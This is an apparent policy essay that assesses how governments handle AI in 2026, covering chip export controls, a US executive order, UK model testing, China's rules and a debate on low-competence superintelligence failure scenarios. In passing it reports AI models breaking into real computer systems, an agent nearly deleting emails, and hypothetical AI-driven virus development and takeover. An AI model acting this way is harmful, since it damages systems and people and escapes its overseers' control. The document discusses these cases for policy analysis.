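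China may have the strongest record of any government on the speed and enforcement of AI rules, but it has used this capacity mostly for political control. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that the Chinese government decides which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public, and a dangerous system would first appear among those models. China's guidance on losing control of AI is voluntary.

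The United States and China have done little together on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the Americans announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump said after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, but *Voice of America* found no such agreement in the written statements. A working incident channel would still be useful, since it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

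### The record by stage

The ratings below are rough, and some of the tasks began only recently.

| Task | Noticing | Choosing | Carrying out | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: chip controls | Early | Bold, then inconsistent | Weak | China has far fewer chips, despite smuggling |
| US: review of new models | Quick, with companies' help | Hasty and secretive | Fast, but without a statute | Slightly better safeguards, much uncertainty |
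| US: weak encryption | Quick, with companies' help | Sensible | Only just begun | Unknown |
| EU: AI Act | Early | Thorough | Late | Mostly unknown |
| UK: model testing | Early | Modest and sensible | Very good | Useful tests, no power to act on them |
| China: public AI services | Early | Aimed at political control | Strong | Tight control of content |
| US and China: joint limits | Late | Vague | Barely begun | None visible |

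Governments have been much better at noticing AI than Soares's account of the pandemic would suggest. Their later steps vary so much, even within the United States, that a single grade for "AI governance" would be misleading. The British and encryption tasks that went best were also among the easiest, so the record does not clearly reverse the pattern Soares describes.

### How AI scores on the causes of competence

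AI accidents now happen often enough to learn from, but the reporting system is poor. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The public heard about them because the company chose to investigate and publish. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* accompanied a report on a fourth incident. A lawyer at LawAI called voluntary reports "insufficient" and asked for mandatory ones, with investigators who can examine serious cases. AI does not yet have an equivalent of the board that investigates air crashes. Feedback is therefore fair for hacking and everyday accidents, but nearly absent for loss of control over a much more capable system.

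Strict AI rules are politically difficult because a few very rich companies would bear most of the cost, while the benefits would go to everyone. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. Trump has acknowledged that a falling stock market was one reason he supported reinstating Huang after Nvidia removed him as chief executive in November. This shows how much access the industry has, but not that money changed any export decision. The companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic objected to the June order but also said that the government should have a legal power to block unsafe models.

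Voters care about AI, though mostly about its local effects. On 3 November 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. The campaigns were mainly about electricity bills, water and pollution. Politicians can win votes by blocking a data centre, but voters would no more notice an avoided catastrophe than a strengthened levee. This factor is mixed for AI, but more favourable than it was for virus research, which few people had heard of before 2020.

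Expertise varies by agency. Britain's institute is strong, and the American testing centre had enough expertise to help check Anthropic's new safeguards. BIS is weaker. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman, blamed its "dysfunction" on political leaders who distrust and sideline career staff (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026)). She opposes the administration, but Kessler, who runs the bureau, also says his investigators have more cases than they can handle.

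AI's strongest point as a policy area is the attention it gets after incidents. The June executive order came less than two months after the announcement of Mythos. The *New York Times* published its investigation of Megaspeed on 10 November 2026. On 16 November, the administration issued a rule requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and banning China from renting large amounts of computing power that it couldn't legally buy. Officials must have been drafting the rule before the article appeared. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures on export controls by the end of the year, and at least some of them had been waiting for months. The scandal seems to have helped proposals that were already finished, as an oil spill did in 1989.

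The remaining gaps are mostly in routine enforcement, such as inspecting warehouses, which gets less attention than announcing a ban. In June, FDD (2026) complained that new guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad let them keep using chips they had bought without a licence and added no way to check future orders. In September, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit networks, was still finding restricted chips in China, some of them at universities.

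### The case for optimism

In the LessWrong debate that John Wentworth started, one participant argued that chip controls showed the US government would not treat AI like gain-of-function research. The controls were disruptive, costly and unprecedented, and nobody had tried anything on that scale for viruses. On this view, AI was already a national security issue, and governments act quickly and accept large costs on such issues.

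The events of 2026 fit this argument well. The United States took years to stop funding risky virus research but only three days to remove a product of one of its most valuable AI companies. The executive order gives leading roles to the NSA, the Treasury and the national cyber director, none of which supervised virus laboratories. The failure over virus research is therefore weaker evidence of how the government will handle AI than it seemed in 2022, though the same president and Congress deal with both.

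Optimists can also point out that first attempts at regulation are usually clumsy. The June order led to better safeguards, earlier testing and several bills that would give the government clearer powers. One of these bills, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing. A government that acts too roughly can learn to act more carefully, and may be easier to correct than one that does nothing.

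### Forceful but not necessarily sane

Pessimists can accept all of this, because a forceful response can still be out of proportion to the risk. In June, the government cut off everyone's access to Fable because of a weakness that other models apparently shared, but left those models on the market. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The order says it doesn't create a licensing system, and Just Security had argued that the courts would block any attempt to run one without legislation. The administration got much the same result through export controls and requests that companies were afraid to refuse.

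National security officials may be working on a different risk from the one that worries Soares, which is that an AI system escapes its makers' control. Chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China. They slow one competitor but do nothing to make the leading American systems safer. The Congressional Research Service observes that federal policy has been moving from AI safety, including whether systems share human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. Security is a real problem and the government is getting better at handling it, but the risk of losing control of a system has received much less attention.

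US policy on chip exports has also been unstable. Within four years, the United States banned some exports, devised a global licensing scheme, abandoned it, approved sales of a better chip and then tightened the rules again. Some of these steps may have been wise, but they can't all have been. A plan that depends on the current rules could fail a month later if they change.

Optimists and pessimists can both be right about different stages. There is good evidence that governments will notice AI and act on it, but also good evidence that we can infer little from this about whether they will target the right problem.

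### Planning for extreme incompetence

Ihor Kendiukhov takes the pessimistic reading further in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He thinks AI safety researchers spend too little time on futures in which people respond extremely badly. Most well-known stories of an AI takeover feature a brilliant machine that outwits a fairly competent society, because they are written to persuade sceptics that even careful people could lose. Kendiukhov asks whether a moderately capable AI could cause a catastrophe in a society that handles new technology badly.

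In one of Kendiukhov's scenarios, AI systems only slightly better than human scientists slowly develop a dangerous virus with help from human sympathisers. Some of the work appears on public blogs. Some people object but have no power to stop it, and those who could are busy or have been told not to worry. Other scenarios include a ministry ordering a company to switch off its safety filters to help industry, and companies leaving out a safeguard because it would raise costs by 2%. Kendiukhov argues that planning for such cases could reveal cheap precautions and correct the belief that people are safe until AI becomes vastly more intelligent than they are.

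The evidence is mostly about companies. At OpenAI, a programming error once reversed a model's training signal, so the model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The staff were asleep until the training finished. At Meta, a director of AI alignment had to run to a computer to stop an AI agent from deleting emails. These stories show that capable organisations make silly mistakes, but Kendiukhov picked them because they show this, and they don't show how often such mistakes happen or how governments behave.

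What governments have done since then supports part of the argument. In June 2026, American officials pushed a company to strengthen its filters, the opposite of what the ministry does in the scenario. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is closer to the scenario, because officials punished the company for keeping limits on the use of its models.

Commenters argued that incompetence also hinders the development of dangerous AI, which requires working chip factories, research laboratories and reliable software. One imagined an internet so full of buggy code, scams and sabotage that AI development stalls. Such disasters might be terrible but still leave survivors who could learn from them. Another commenter hoped that a damaging near miss would make organisations more careful, and Kendiukhov agreed that most futures in which humanity survives probably include one.

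A third noticed that people who expect governments to be incompetent usually want to pause AI development. These views fit together awkwardly, because a worldwide pause would require more competence from governments than almost any other policy. Someone who accepts Kendiukhov's premise has more reason to look for precautions that would still work if officials ignored or misunderstood them.

### How far to rely on governments

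On the optimistic reading, advocates can do the most good by influencing action that is coming anyway. The White House signed an order eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, which is too little time to work out a good policy from scratch. Anyone who already had a finished proposal, or trusted people inside the agencies, would have had a much better chance of improving the order. Money for enforcement would probably help more than another ban, because the existing bans cover more than BIS can police.

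On the pessimistic reading, advocates should be careful about which powers they ask for. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and to come with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president. Such limits would slow down a wise government in an emergency, but they are worth the delay to someone who expects governments to be forceful and erratic, as the June order gives fair reason to do.

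The June order applied to foreign nationals everywhere and took effect the same evening. An organisation outside the United States that depends on one American model, such as a hospital or ministry, therefore needs a replacement ready, whatever it thinks of Washington's motives. Allied governments that rely on early access for their own safety tests face the same problem.

AI companies have to decide how much to rely on official oversight for safety. A company can treat its own checks as the first of several if governments will test models well. Otherwise, its checks may be the only ones, and they need to be easy enough to run that nobody is tempted to skip them. Companies also need to decide beforehand which orders they would contest. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours and argued about it afterwards, which worked because the order was, if anything, too cautious. An equally hasty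 order to remove a safeguard could cause harm before the dispute was resolved.
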